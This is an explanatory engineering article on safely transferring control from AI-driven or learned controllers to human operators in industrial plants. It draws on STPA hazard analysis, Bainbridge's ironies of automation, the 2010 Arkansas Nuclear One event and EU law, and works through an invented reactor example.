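# Safe transition from autonomous to manual control in AI-driven industrial systems

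## What handing back control means and why it can be dangerous

Refineries, power stations, chemical plants and drilling rigs run mostly under automatic control, while human operators supervise and step in when something goes wrong. A handback is the transfer of control from the automatic system to a human operator, whether the system or the operator starts it. Engineers have worried about handbacks for more than forty years, and they have new reason to worry now that machine-learning systems have begun to run real equipment. *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues, 2025) makes safe transfer of control the main test of whether a nuclear plant can have high levels of automation. The plant's designers must show that control can pass between AI and human, in either direction, at acceptable risk.

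A bad transfer can be a hazard in its own right, separate from the fault that led to it. In 2010, at the US nuclear plant Arkansas Nuclear One, an incomplete transfer of the control rods from automatic to manual control increased reactor power within about 40 seconds and also raised coolant pressure.

### How plant control works

The basic unit is the control loop. As defined in *Control Loop*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, sensors measure a quantity and send the measurement to a controller, which uses a setpoint to work out a command for an actuator, such as a valve or motor, to carry out. The setpoint is the value at which the controller tries to hold the measured quantity. After the actuator changes the process, the sensors measure the result and the loop repeats.

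Take an invented and much simplified chemical reactor. Its contents normally sit at 80 °C, and a cooling valve normally stands 60% open. The temperature changes, in °C per minute, by

d + 0.02 × (60 − valve %)

where d is extra heat release from the reaction, normally 0. With the valve at 60% and no extra heat, nothing moves. Close the valve completely and the reactor heats by 1.2 °C a minute; open it fully and it cools by 0.8. Full cooling can therefore cancel an extra heat release of up to 0.8 °C a minute and no more. (In a real reactor the reaction would usually speed up as it got hotter, and the valve would take time to travel. The formula ignores both.)

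The basic control system is the conventional system that holds the reactor at its setpoint by moving the valve. From a screen in the control room, the operator can use it to change the setpoint, or switch the loop to manual and choose the valve opening directly. A separate safety instrumented system forces the plant to a safe condition when a measurement crosses a set limit. The textbook chapter *Safety instrumented functions and systems* compares such protection to the over-temperature switch in a clothes dryer, which cuts off the heat whatever the rest of the machine is doing. In the example reactor, this safety trip comes at 95 °C, which is only 15 °C above the normal running temperature, and the operator has to work within that margin.

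A learned controller is one that adjusts equipment or setpoints by itself and whose behaviour comes wholly or partly from machine learning. Some learned controllers only write setpoints, while the basic control system makes the fast valve adjustments and continues to make them if the learned controller stops. Others move the equipment directly, so nothing holds the temperature when they stop unless someone has set up the basic control system to take over the loop. The example reactor has this riskier arrangement, because its learned controller commands the cooling valve.

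The Drilling and Wells Interoperability Standard (DWIS) is an industry project to give drilling systems from different suppliers a common interface. Its *Drilling and Wells Interoperability Standard Glossary* distinguishes an "advisor", an outside algorithm with no equipment of its own, from an "auxiliary system", which includes control of equipment. Both work alongside an automated drilling control system that governs all access to the rig's machines. A system that only advises never holds control, so it has none to hand back. The *Journal of Petroleum Technology* describes three modes of use. In shadow mode, the software runs in parallel without affecting the operation. In advisory mode, people may take its advice. Handback becomes a problem in closed-loop mode, where the software controls hardware while the driller keeps the authority to override.

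### Automation and autonomy

To drill an oil well, a crew turns a long, slender string of pipe with a bit at the end while pumps push fluid down the pipe and back up around it. Most real-time measurements come from the surface, so nobody has a full view of what is happening at the bottom, and surprises are routine. For this reason, *Autonomous Decision-Making While Drilling* (2021), by a team at the Norwegian research institute NORCE, distinguishes automated systems, which can control, from autonomous ones, which must also respond to unexpected situations.

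Their own system illustrates such a response. It looks for the series of actions with the shortest expected time to the planned depth. This expected time is the duration of the actions plus, for each possible incident, its probability multiplied by the time needed to deal with it. Drilling hard shortens the actions but may increase the expected time spent on incidents. In a simulated rig, the system drilled aggressively while conditions were good and its estimates were fairly certain, and became more cautious as they deteriorated. According to DigiWells' *2025 Friday show* (2025), a news item from a drilling research centre, the NORCE team has also drilled 500 m autonomously on a full-scale rig.

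"Autonomous" has no settled meaning, though. The DWIS glossary requires an autonomous system to learn from experience as well, which NORCE's distinction does not. *AI still requires human expertise to close the loop, says industry panel* (Whitfield, 2026) reports a more practical test from Ryan Carroll of the oilfield service company SLB. Carroll says autonomy needs both adaptability and context, meaning some account of what the surrounding control loops are meant to achieve. Without both, a steering tool set to hold a line will keep steering to it even when events elsewhere in the well mean that it should stop matching its setpoints.

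A merely automated system hands back control at the first situation its rules don't cover, which may be quite ordinary. An autonomous system handles most unexpected situations itself, so the operator has to take over only in those it could not handle.

### Three ways a handback begins

An operator who decides to take control may choose a bad moment, even though a handover started by a person looks like the safest kind. Mascherona and colleagues list taking over without good cause, and without fully understanding the current state of the process, as an unsafe action. Operators may take over simply because they distrust the automation. In *Challenges and Opportunities of Implementing the Operators' Perspective*, Holen, Aalberg and Johnsen (2023) analysed interviews with 27 professionals connected to two drilling automation projects. Some interviewees described crews who had switched off automated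 systems that were perfectly adequate for the job.

The system may instead request that the operator take over. A request can give the operator some warning, but its value depends almost entirely on how early it comes. If it comes only once the process has entered its critical phase, the operator takes over when the problem is at its worst.

In the remaining case, the system fails, and nobody chooses when control is handed back. DWIS's *Drilling Process Protection* covers two such failures: an automated control function breaks down, or an outside application loses its connection to the rig. The second is easy to overlook because the algorithm may still be running normally on a server while its commands no longer arrive.

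### Why stopping and letting go can both do harm

When a controller is in trouble, shutting everything down is often the right response if doing so is cheap and leaves the plant safe. But Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, point out that a shutdown after which the system no longer exerts any control can be extremely unsafe, as it would be in a self-driving car or an aircraft. They argue that people generally want a shutdown to be a safe handoff to humans or to another system, so they treat shutdown as a special case of handoff.

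A well, like the aircraft, cannot always be stopped safely. The NORCE team notes that drilling too slowly causes incidents of its own, because the rock around the open hole goes unprotected for too long and may become unstable. Pulling the pipe up lowers the pressure at the bottom of the well, and lowering the pipe raises it. Halting at the wrong point in such a sequence has consequences, even if the screen shows no action.

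The other obvious response is to release the controls and let the operator deal with the problem. Holen and colleagues found that when an automated drilling system reached its operating limits, it turned itself off, and the operator then had to decide what to do with an impaired understanding of the situation. Their interviews cannot show how often this happened or whether anyone was harmed, but they do establish that designers build systems that release control abruptly. In aviation, an abrupt release ended in a fatal crash in 2009, when the autopilot of Air France flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic and the crew lost control of the aircraft. Thorogood (2014), who reviewed the accident for lessons in drilling, highlights the highly automated flight deck, the sudden onset and the many ambiguous signals. He also warns that drilling is less forgiving than aviation in some respects, because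 its operations rarely settle into a steady state and its systems are poorly integrated.

Safe mode management is a third option between these two. It puts the system into a temporary safe state so that the operator has time to understand what is going on, as Rodica Mihai of NORCE describes in an article from Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic explanation of why a trained operator needs that time. The paper is mainly an argument built on other people's studies, and it goes roughly as follows.

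Designers tend to regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them from the system. Operators are left with the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection for which designers may have provided little support. Operators must monitor the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, take over or call someone who can.

Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes the process oscillate around the target. After a long period of monitoring an automated system, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. Such an operator also cannot easily tell whether an odd response comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction earlier. Because a takeover usually means that something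 is already wrong, it requires more than average skill from an operator whose skill has declined.

Operators' knowledge of the process also fades without practice, because people recall more easily what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on skills their operators had gained from earlier manual work, which the next generation would not have.

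An operator taking over also needs to know the present state of the plant. A person in active control has predictions and half-made decisions about what the process will do next, and these take time to build. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get the feel of the process. An operator who must act at once after hours of automatic running has had no such time and knows little about the current state of the process.

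Bainbridge thought operators could not keep up by watching more closely. Vigilance studies had found that even highly motivated people cannot watch a source effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Alarms can monitor the process instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators write a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A more basic problem is that if the company installed the computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, no person can check its decisions as it makes them.

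Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose that in the example reactor the extra heat release d rises to 0.5 °C a minute. The learned controller opens the valve to 85%, the two terms of the formula cancel, and the thermometer still reads 80 °C. The fault shows only in the valve position, which the operator may not be watching. If control now passes to an operator who returns the valve to its usual 60%, the reactor will heat by 0.5 °C a minute and trip after 30 minutes. At d = 0.8 the temperature still looks normal, but the valve is fully open and the plant has no spare cooling.

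Bainbridge's last irony is that the automated systems that work best, and so need people least often, may need the greatest investment in training their operators. Her paper does not settle how fast skills fade or how long a given takeover lasts, which have to be measured, but the structure of her argument has held up well. Drilling Contractor (2024), a trade magazine, carried much the same analysis of AI in drilling. People in this analysis get the jobs that are too rare or too complex to automate, and odd chores that would cost more to automate than they are worth, such as making up for systems that do not connect.

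### What a learned controller adds

Bainbridge set two conditions that are directly relevant to machine learning. First, if people have to monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them using methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if this is less efficient. Second, automatic systems should make their failures obvious.

Learned controllers have trouble with both. According to Mascherona and colleagues, the performance of what they call narrow AI depends heavily on its training data, it cannot adapt to unforeseen situations without retraining or reprogramming, and its decisions can be hard to explain. A learned controller that meets unfamiliar data may keep issuing commands that look the same as good ones. Automation can be opaque without machine learning too. The people Holen and colleagues interviewed complained that they could not follow the calculations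 behind automated drilling systems. But a conventional controller at least has a written rule that an engineer can look up afterwards.

Even a good model can become less accurate without any change to its code. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, guidance that the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with its Australian counterpart and others, lists the drift of process models over time as a risk. Poor measurements are another problem. John de Wardt, a drilling consultant on the panel that Whitfield covered, cited a 2014 study of six rigs in which about 24% of the drilling data were inaccurate. The study is old and its sample is small, but de Wardt maintained that the data are still not good enough for automation and AI.

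The most troubling problem for handback is that the AI and the operator are likely to fail together. A situation missing from the training data is often one that has rarely or never occurred at the plant, so the operator who takes over has probably not seen it either. In a slide presentation, the assurance company DNV (2024) calls transparency and explainability key to safe human supervision, and notes that little human-factors research exists on AI in time-critical systems.

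### The case for automation, and for having no human fallback

None of this shows that plants would be safer with people at the controls throughout. JPT's *An Innovative Approach to Well Safety by Increasing Operational Awareness* cites industry statistics that attribute most well-control incidents (failures to keep fluids in the rock from flowing into the well) to human factors, including misread data and late reactions. A machine that reads the data correctly and reacts in time would prevent some of those. The figures call for some caution, because incident statistics leave out the times an operator prevented an incident, and because operators who are handed only the hard cases will look error-prone. Still, automation has a real safety benefit, and some events require it. *Drilling Systems Automation* (2023), a conference paper, notes that certain drilling events happen so fast that the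 rig's own control system has to respond. Mascherona and colleagues go further and include phases of operation in which only the machine can control the process safely, which would make it a mistake to hand control to a person during those phases.

If people are such a poor backup, designers might build systems that do without them. The NORCE team considers two paths to fully autonomous drilling. One keeps a human operator for situations from which the system cannot recover, and the other designs the system from scratch never to need help. The second may be necessary in space exploration, where distance and signal delay rule out human intervention. The team chose the first, reasoning that a driller is always available on a rig.

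Bainbridge's argument shows that an operator's availability is a weak reason to hand over control, and the same paper acknowledges that the driller's awareness of the situation may be very low while the autonomous system is in control. Its design therefore limits the commands that reach the machines, detects and responds to incidents automatically, and manages the transition to manual control. Designing a system without a human fallback is harder because its designers have to provide in advance for failures that nobody has thought of, and Mascherona and colleagues rule out this approach for nuclear plants at present.

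A designer can make this choice separately for each type of failure. Bainbridge advised automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. Manual shutdown is usable where the process can be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. Failures that unfold within seconds and without warning need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she advised against building the process.

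## Requirements for a safe handback: hazard analysis, law and standards

A designer who keeps the operator as a fallback needs written requirements for the transfer of control, each precise enough to test whether a plant meets it. Law and standards supply some of these requirements, but most have to come from a hazard analysis of the particular plant, because no general rule can specify what a particular cooling valve should do while an operator is taking over.

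### The transfer that never took place

A single missing check led to the 2010 event at Arkansas Nuclear One. The fullest account is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Operator Performance Issues Involving Reactivity Management at Nuclear Power Plants* (2010), a draft notice to plants. The NRC's index, *Information Notices* (2011), dates the final version, Information Notice 2011-02, to 31 January 2011.

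On 25 April 2010, Unit 1 was holding at about 20% power just after a refuelling outage. That figure was calculated from the heat the plant was producing, a method called a heat balance. The neutron instruments outside the core read about 30%, and technicians were going to adjust them to match the heat balance. The automatic control system used the same instruments to move the control rods, so it would react to the adjustment as if the reactor's power had changed. The procedure therefore began with an operator putting the rod control station in manual.

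A technician told an operator that the team was ready to place the system in manual. The operator answered that it was in manual, and nobody changed the setting. When the technicians adjusted the instruments, the rods withdrew for about 38 seconds, until the reactor tripped automatically with indicated power at 49.55%. The operators had no time to work out why the rods were moving.

The protection worked. According to the plant's notification in the NRC's *Event Notification Report for April 27, 2010* (2010), one protection channel tripped on high power (setpoint 50%) and another on high coolant pressure. All the rods went fully in, and none of the safety valves on the primary coolant system lifted.

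Mascherona and colleagues cite the event as a transfer that the operators did not complete. More exactly, the transfer never began, though at least one person believed it had finished. No AI was involved, and the NRC's account mentions no broken equipment. It lists the causes as failure to follow a procedure, a miscommunication, a missing briefing and weak supervision.

A design requirement could have caught the mistake, whoever made it, by forbidding calibration until the rod control station's own status signal read "manual", even if an operator said it was in manual. An interlock could enforce this, or the technician could be required to read the station's indicator before touching the instruments. The NRC's notice imposed no new requirements and left each plant to decide what to do.

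### How STPA works

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding requirements like this one before an accident exposes the need for them. Nancy Leveson of MIT developed it, and her 2018 handbook with John Thomas sets it out in four steps. Many older methods start from how a component could break, but STPA starts from control because an accident can happen even when every part works as built. A human or machine controller may give a command that is wrong in the circumstances.

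The analyst begins by naming the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard here is a state of the system that will cause a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. For the example reactor, the loss might be an injury or a toxic release, and the hazard might be a temperature above 95 °C.

The next step is a diagram of the control structure that shows who commands what and what information comes back. The operator and the learned controller both command the basic control system, which commands the cooling valve. Temperature and valve position travel back up. Drawing the diagram often reveals missing feedback, such as when a mode indicator shows which button the operator pressed instead of which controller is in command.

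The analyst then takes each command in turn and looks for circumstances in which it would be unsafe. STPA provides four prompts:

- nobody gives the command when the plant needs it;
- somebody gives it when it does harm;
- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- it stops too soon or goes on too long.

Each answer is an "unsafe control action". To be usable, it must specify the controller, the command and the circumstances. An analyst can turn "The operator takes the valve after it has been fully open for five minutes" into a requirement almost mechanically, whereas "The operator takes over too late" is too vague to design against.

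The last step is to look for causes. Often the controller's model of the process is wrong, as the Arkansas operator's model of the rod station was. A correct command may also fail to reach the equipment. These causes lead to further requirements, usually for sensors, displays and communication links.

### Seven control actions and how they become unsafe

Mascherona and colleagues applied STPA to the transfer of control in small modular reactors, a newer kind of nuclear plant that relies heavily on passive physical effects for safety but still needs some active control. They start from the hazard of an inadequate transfer of responsibility between machine and human, in either direction, that leads to a temporary or permanent loss of control over radiological hazards. This definition requires an analyst to look for bad transfers even in a plant where the AI and the operator each perform well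 separately.

They define five levels of automation and find that the handback problem arises at levels 3 and 4. At level 3, shared control, the machine does routine work and the operator keeps the authority to step in, for example when a safety margin is lost, the automation develops a fault or the plant departs from the conditions it was designed for. At level 4, supervisory control, the machine runs the process under constant human supervision, and the operator intervenes in an emergency or when the machine requests it. The problem doesn't arise below these levels, where the operator always has control, or above them, where the machine makes all the decisions.

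Seven generic control actions cover both levels. The table sorts the unsafe versions that Mascherona and colleagues published.

| Control action | Absent or wrong | Badly timed or incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Operator watches for triggers | Does not watch while the machine is in control | Goes on watching after a trigger has appeared, instead of taking over |
| Machine watches for triggers and checks itself | Does not watch, misreads a trigger or watches for the wrong ones | Stops watching before the takeover has started or finished |
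| Machine requests a takeover | Makes no request although a trigger is present | Makes the request late, or once the process is already in a critical phase that the operator should control |
| Operator requests control back | Makes no request although a trigger is present, or makes one without a trigger in a phase the machine should control | Makes the request after undue delay, or does not complete the takeover |
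| Operator takes control | Does not take over when the machine requests it and a critical trigger is present | Takes over before being ready, without fully knowing the state of the process |
| Operator passes control to the machine | Keeps control in a phase that only the machine can handle safely | Passes control while a trigger is still present |
| Machine takes control from the operator | Leaves control with an operator who is incapacitated, or in a phase that only the machine can handle safely | Takes control after the critical phase has begun, or long after the operator became inactive |

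The paper describes this as only a fragment of the analysis, and applying STPA's prompts quickly reveals two omissions. The machine could request a takeover when nothing is wrong, which interrupts the operator and teaches the crew to ignore later requests. It could also take control from an alert operator who has good reason to leave the process alone. The second omission matters a good deal because a machine that can override an inactive operator needs some way to tell whether that operator is failing to respond or deliberately waiting.

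The table also shows that an operator who has just received a takeover request may have no safe option, since both waiting and taking over without understanding the process are unsafe. The designer has to give the operator time to understand the process, through either an earlier request or a temporary safe state, because better instructions will not help.

The paper lists several technical causes: missing or false sensor signals, failed hardware, gaps in training data, and software that treats noise as a real signal or concentrates on a less important task. The human causes are too little or too much trust in the automation, poor training and distraction. A display may also present the trigger badly, or someone may have switched it off. The analysis is generic, and the paper proposes trying it next on a real case, automated reactor start-up. It gives designers a good set of questions but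 no evidence that a plant built from the answers is safer.

### Four requirements for the example reactor

Four of the unsafe actions lead to the following requirements. The time and valve limits are placeholders that a designer would have to check against the time an operator needs.

1. *Late request.* When the cooling valve has stood above 90% for one minute, the learned controller must request a takeover within 5 seconds. At 90% the reactor has only 0.2 °C a minute of cooling in reserve. To test this, an engineer raises the extra heat release in a simulator to 0.65 °C a minute, which needs a valve opening of 92.5%, and checks that the request arrives while the temperature is still 80 °C. A requirement based on temperature alone would pass a controller that hid the problem until it had no cooling left.

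2. *Release before the takeover is finished.* The learned controller must keep commanding the valve until the basic control system confirms that it has taken over the command. Suppose that the command disappeared while the extra heat release was 0.5 °C a minute, and the valve closed. The reactor would heat by 1.7 °C a minute and trip in just under 9 minutes. The test is to block the confirmation signal and check that the learned controller holds on. A controller that has crashed cannot hold on to anything, so this requirement needs a companion: the basic control system must take the valve on its own when commands stop arriving.

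3. *Incomplete takeover.* The operator's screen may show "manual" only when the basic control system reports that it is accepting the operator's valve commands and rejecting those of the learned controller. The engineer disables the switch, selects manual, and checks that the screen still shows automatic control and raises an alarm. With the switch repaired and manual selected again, the engineer sends a command from the learned controller and checks that the valve stays where it is. This is the Arkansas requirement in another plant.

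4. *Return to the machine while the trigger persists.* The basic control system must refuse to give the valve back to the learned controller while the condition that caused the handback is still present. The engineer tries to return control with the valve at 92.5% and expects a refusal.

All of them depend on signals that may be wrong. If the valve sticks at 70% while its position sensor reads 92.5%, the operator receives a takeover request with a false explanation. An analyst would therefore repeat the analysis and add requirements for the sensor. The Arkansas requirement can also pass on a test bench but fail in a control room where another window covers the mode indicator.

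### STPA beside the older methods

STPA's popularity among safety researchers is not evidence that it finds more hazards. *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, an Australian study by Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues, compared STPA with three other methods in three one-day workshops, each with eight or nine people from the mining industry. The workshops covered driverless haul trucks, automated longwall mining (cutting coal along a long underground face) and remotely operated coal processing.

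Two of the three rival methods were traditional. In a hazard identification (HAZID) study, a group lists unwanted events with their causes, consequences and controls. Failure mode and effects criticality analysis (FMECA) rates the ways each part of the equipment could fail. The third method, Strategies Analysis for Enhancing Resilience (SAfER), is newer and concentrates on how people might respond in practice, whether by following the procedure, guessing, copying what worked last time, or doing nothing.

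No single method was enough. Participants found HAZID easy to use and the most useful for identifying threats, while SAfER scored highest for overall effectiveness. STPA, FMECA and SAfER were each narrower in scope but more detailed, with STPA best suited to finding gaps in the design of a control system. Hassall and colleagues suggest a combination that, for a new system, would start with STPA's diagram of how people and machines interact, continue with an FMECA that uses STPA's prompts, and finish with a refined SAfER.

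The comparison put STPA at a disadvantage. Each method had about 75 minutes, including the introduction, and STPA came last, after the group had already discussed the same operation three times. The scenarios were hypothetical, and much of the evidence is participants' opinion. The study therefore shows more about what newcomers can do with STPA in a short session than about what a trained analyst would find.

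The suggestion to combine methods still holds for handbacks. STPA will identify that the operator could move the valve to an unsafe position after taking over. SAfER adds a likely reason, that the operator returns the valve to 60% because that setting has always worked.

### What the law requires

As of October 2026, the law that binds a plant designer is mostly general safety law. In the UK, the duty is to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable. Mascherona and colleagues explain that the designer must argue, with evidence, that every reasonably practicable precaution is in place and that the cost of any further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. For a takeover, they say the steps are to find the causes of bad transfers, apply recognised good practice, and add safety margins and layers of defence against causes nobody has found. The duty does not itself require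 a numerical risk estimate, they explain, but if necessary the designer also calculates probabilities and compares them with the regulator's targets. Because good practice is part of the argument, a designer who ignores a voluntary standard may have to justify that choice to a regulator.

The European Union's Seveso III Directive requires operators of sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances to take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents. It contains no rules specific to AI.

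Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a legal requirement for handback. Providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk (the companies that develop them or market them under their own names) must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice anomalies, stay aware of the risk of relying on it too much, and override its output. They must also be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or something similar.

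Because Article 14 refers to a safe state, the stop button in the example reactor has to pass the valve to the basic control system as well as cut off the learned controller. Otherwise, nothing would control the valve. Article 14 also limits the last control action in the table, since an operator must still be able to override the machine after it has taken control from them.

But a safe handback needs more than a power to intervene. Article 14 sets no minimum warning time and does not require confirmation that a transfer is complete. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) argues that a transparent interface is not enough for oversight and that designers must add a step for a smooth and safe transition to the operator. Its evidence is modest. It draws on twelve articles, picked from an existing database because they used the word "oversight", and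 much of the material is about cars and ships. Arkansas supports the argument independently, because the operators there had full power to put the rods in manual and that was not enough.

Article 14 also does not yet apply. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new start dates for the duties on high-risk systems: 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those in critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already covers.

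Many learned controllers may not count as high-risk under the Act. Its critical infrastructure category covers safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, in road traffic and in digital infrastructure, but not in chemical production or oil drilling. Whether AI inside a product counts as high-risk also depends heavily on what "safety component" means.

A recital in the Omnibus, part of the preamble that guides interpretation, narrows that meaning. An AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if the provider intends it solely for automation or performance optimisation. If a supplier sold the example reactor's learned controller as a way to improve yield, the controller would have no safety function under this test, even though it could overheat the reactor by closing the valve.

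But the supplier should not count on an exemption. The Act's definition as passed in 2024 also included components whose failure endangers people or property, and a cooling controller easily fits that description. Anyone relying on the exemption needs to check the amended definition. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, is a convenient starting point. The legal category does not change the hazard or the need to analyse it.

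### Machinery and the gap until 2028

The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the Omnibus changed the AI Act so that its technical requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. The aim was to spare manufacturers two assessments of the same machine.

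The European Commission must reinstate the requirements by writing them into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028, through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the amendment, the Commission must carry over the part of the AI Act that contains Article 14, along with the articles on quality management, automatic logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents.

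Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects to the interval before the delegated act arrives. During that time, manufacturers may choose to follow standards written for the AI Act, but a standard cannot give workers a protection that the law does not guarantee. EUROGIP would answer that the Machinery Regulation's essential health and safety requirements still apply in full, though it concedes that the result depends on what the delegated act contains.

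For handback, the gap is narrower than Social Europe suggests. The Machinery Regulation already requires that the operating mode a person selects override every other mode except the emergency stop. Where a machine has several control positions, using one must lock out the others, except for stop controls. Machines whose control logic evolves by itself must stay within their defined task and be correctable at all times. A manufacturer could derive the third requirement for the example reactor from these rules. In the meantime, machinery is not subject to the AI Act's wider duties, such as those on training data.

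The regulation also leaves out much industrial equipment. It applies to machines, so in a chemical process it covers only items such as pumps and mixers. It excludes machinery on mobile offshore units, which include many of the rigs that might use autonomous drilling.

### Voluntary standards and official guidance

ISO/IEC TS 8200 is the international document that deals most directly with transfer of control. ISO and its sister body IEC published it in 2024 as a technical specification, a form they use when a subject is still developing or lacks enough agreement for a full standard. Its framework for the controllability of automated AI systems covers whether people can observe the system's state, how the system moves between states, how control passes from one party to another and the resources this takes, how to handle uncertainty during the transfer, and how to verify all of these. Because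 it applies to every kind of AI system, it can give a designer a structure and a vocabulary but not the limits for a particular valve.

IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for safety instrumented systems, is older and much better established. Its second edition dates from 2016, with an amendment in 2017. The standard itself is voluntary, but regulators such as the UK's Health and Safety Executive treat it as good practice. It is based on layers of protection, each of which reduces the risk left by the others. An operator who responds to an alarm can be one of these layers, but only if the response does not depend on whatever has failed. If the alarm and the response run through the basic control system, the designer may claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk.

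Some invented figures show why the operator's warning should be independent of the learned controller. Suppose that the controller needs manual intervention once a year, the operator fails to intervene successfully one time in ten, and the safety trip fails one time in a hundred. The reactor then exceeds 95 °C unprotected about once in a thousand years (1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year). If the operator's only warning comes from the controller itself, a controller failure may also disable the warning. The designer then cannot count the operator as a safeguard, and the estimate rises to once in a hundred years. Restoring the original rate would require a trip that fails a tenth as often or a warning from a source independent of the controller.

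Even with an independent alarm, the tenfold claim may be too optimistic. Engineers became used to such figures in plants where operators handled the process regularly. An operator who has watched a learned controller for months may not do as well because, as Bainbridge argued, skills fade without use.

Official guidance on AI in operational technology, the computer systems that run physical equipment, is recent and not binding. On 3 December 2025, NSA (2025) announced joint guidance from agencies including CISA and the FBI in the United States and the cybersecurity authorities of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance warns about process models drifting and AI bypassing safety processes.

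The final part of CISA's joint guidance on AI in operational technology (OT) covers human decision-making, failsafe mechanisms and anomaly detection, according to SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*. Inside Telecom's *CISA, Five Eyes Partners Guidance on AI Integration in OT Systems* reports that a person should have to intervene before an AI model takes a potentially dangerous action, and that the system should be able to "fail gracefully without disrupting critical operations".

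The requirement to "fail gracefully" can't be tested until someone defines a graceful failure for the plant in question. The advice about human intervention also needs care. In the example reactor, closing the valve is dangerous, but opening it rarely is. A rule that made the learned controller wait for approval before any large valve movement would also delay cooling.

### What the specification has to define

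A more usable checklist comes from medicine. The University of York's *Handling change during operation* gives clinicians practical guidance on cases such as an AI system that adjusts a patient's insulin infusion. It was not tested in industrial plants, but it breaks the handover down into items that someone must decide in advance, and these apply well to industry too. The right-hand column below applies them to the example reactor, again with placeholder numbers.

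| Item | What the designer must decide | Example reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Soft limit | The point the AI may pass but which warns of a coming handover | Valve above 80% for one minute |
| Hard limit | The point the process must never pass under the AI's authority | 90 °C, which is 5 °C below the safety trip |
| Transfer state | What the AI does while the handover is under way, and for how long | Holds the last valve opening for up to 10 minutes |
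| Safe state | What the AI does after it has given up control | Keeps calculating but cannot send commands |
| Re-engagement criteria | What must be true before the AI may control again | No trigger for 30 minutes, cause known, operator agrees |
| Audit log | What the person taking over needs to see of the recent past | Temperature, valve opening and triggers for the last hour |

The transfer state deserves the most thought. York offers three choices: the AI continues its function, holds its output steady, or returns to the last output known to be good. This choice arises, for example, when the learned controller requests a takeover with the extra heat release at 0.65 °C a minute and the valve at 92.5%.

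Returning to the output with the longest good record would mean setting the valve to 60%, and the reactor would then trip in about 23 minutes. Letting the controller carry on would keep the temperature level for as long as cooling lasts, but the controller may be the source of the trouble. Holding the valve at 92.5% avoids both problems for a while. If the heat release rose to 1.0 °C a minute during the wait, the temperature would climb by 0.35 °C a minute, or 3.5 °C over the permitted ten minutes.

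York's "safe state" describes what the AI does after giving up control, whether it switches off or stays on standby. Industrial readers may mistake this for the condition of the plant, which is what "temporary safe state" refers to. A specification has to define both. An AI on standby can resume more easily, but a controller that keeps calculating while an operator moves the valve may build up a command that no longer fits the process.

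York includes the audit log to help the person who is about to take over, whereas investigators normally read such logs after an accident. The operator therefore needs a short display that can be understood in seconds, and investigators probably need a separate, complete record.

An industrial specification also needs a set of entries for each operating phase, which the York list leaves out. Holding the last valve opening may be reasonable in steady production. During start-up, when the heat release is changing on purpose, the same rule could leave the reactor with cooling that no longer matches the heat it produces.

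## The time and information an operator needs to take over

The ten-minute hold and the other time limits in the example specification were placeholders. To replace them, a designer has to compare the time available with the time required. The time available is how long the plant takes to reach a dangerous limit, counted from the first signal that could alert the operator. The time required is how long the operator and the process together need to prevent that. A handback can work only if the time available is longer than the time required, and the difference is the margin.

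### Working out the margin

The time required has four parts: noticing the signal, diagnosing the problem, acting, and waiting for the process to respond. The wait is easy to leave out because nobody is doing anything, but in an overheating process, for example, the temperature keeps rising until the extra cooling takes effect.

Suppose the extra heat release d in the example reactor jumps to 0.5 °C a minute. The learned controller should open the cooling valve to 85%, but a fault leaves it at 60%. The reactor then heats at that rate and would trip at 95 °C after 30 minutes. If the first alarm sounds at 88 °C, 16 minutes in, the operator has 14 minutes left before the trip.

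This example allows the operator 1 minute to notice the alarm, 6 to diagnose the problem and decide what to do, and 2 to take control and open the valve fully. It allows another 4 for the cooling to take effect, a delay that the simple reactor formula leaves out. The total is 13 minutes, which leaves a margin of one minute, and the temperature peaks at 94.5 °C. Lowering the alarm threshold to 85 °C increases the time available to 20 minutes and the margin to seven.

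The lower alarm also makes it possible to meet one of the specification's earlier placeholder requirements, that the process must never pass 90 °C under the AI's authority. With the alarm at 85 °C, the reactor is at 89.5 °C when the operator finishes opening the valve, compared with 92.5 °C when the alarm is at 88 °C.

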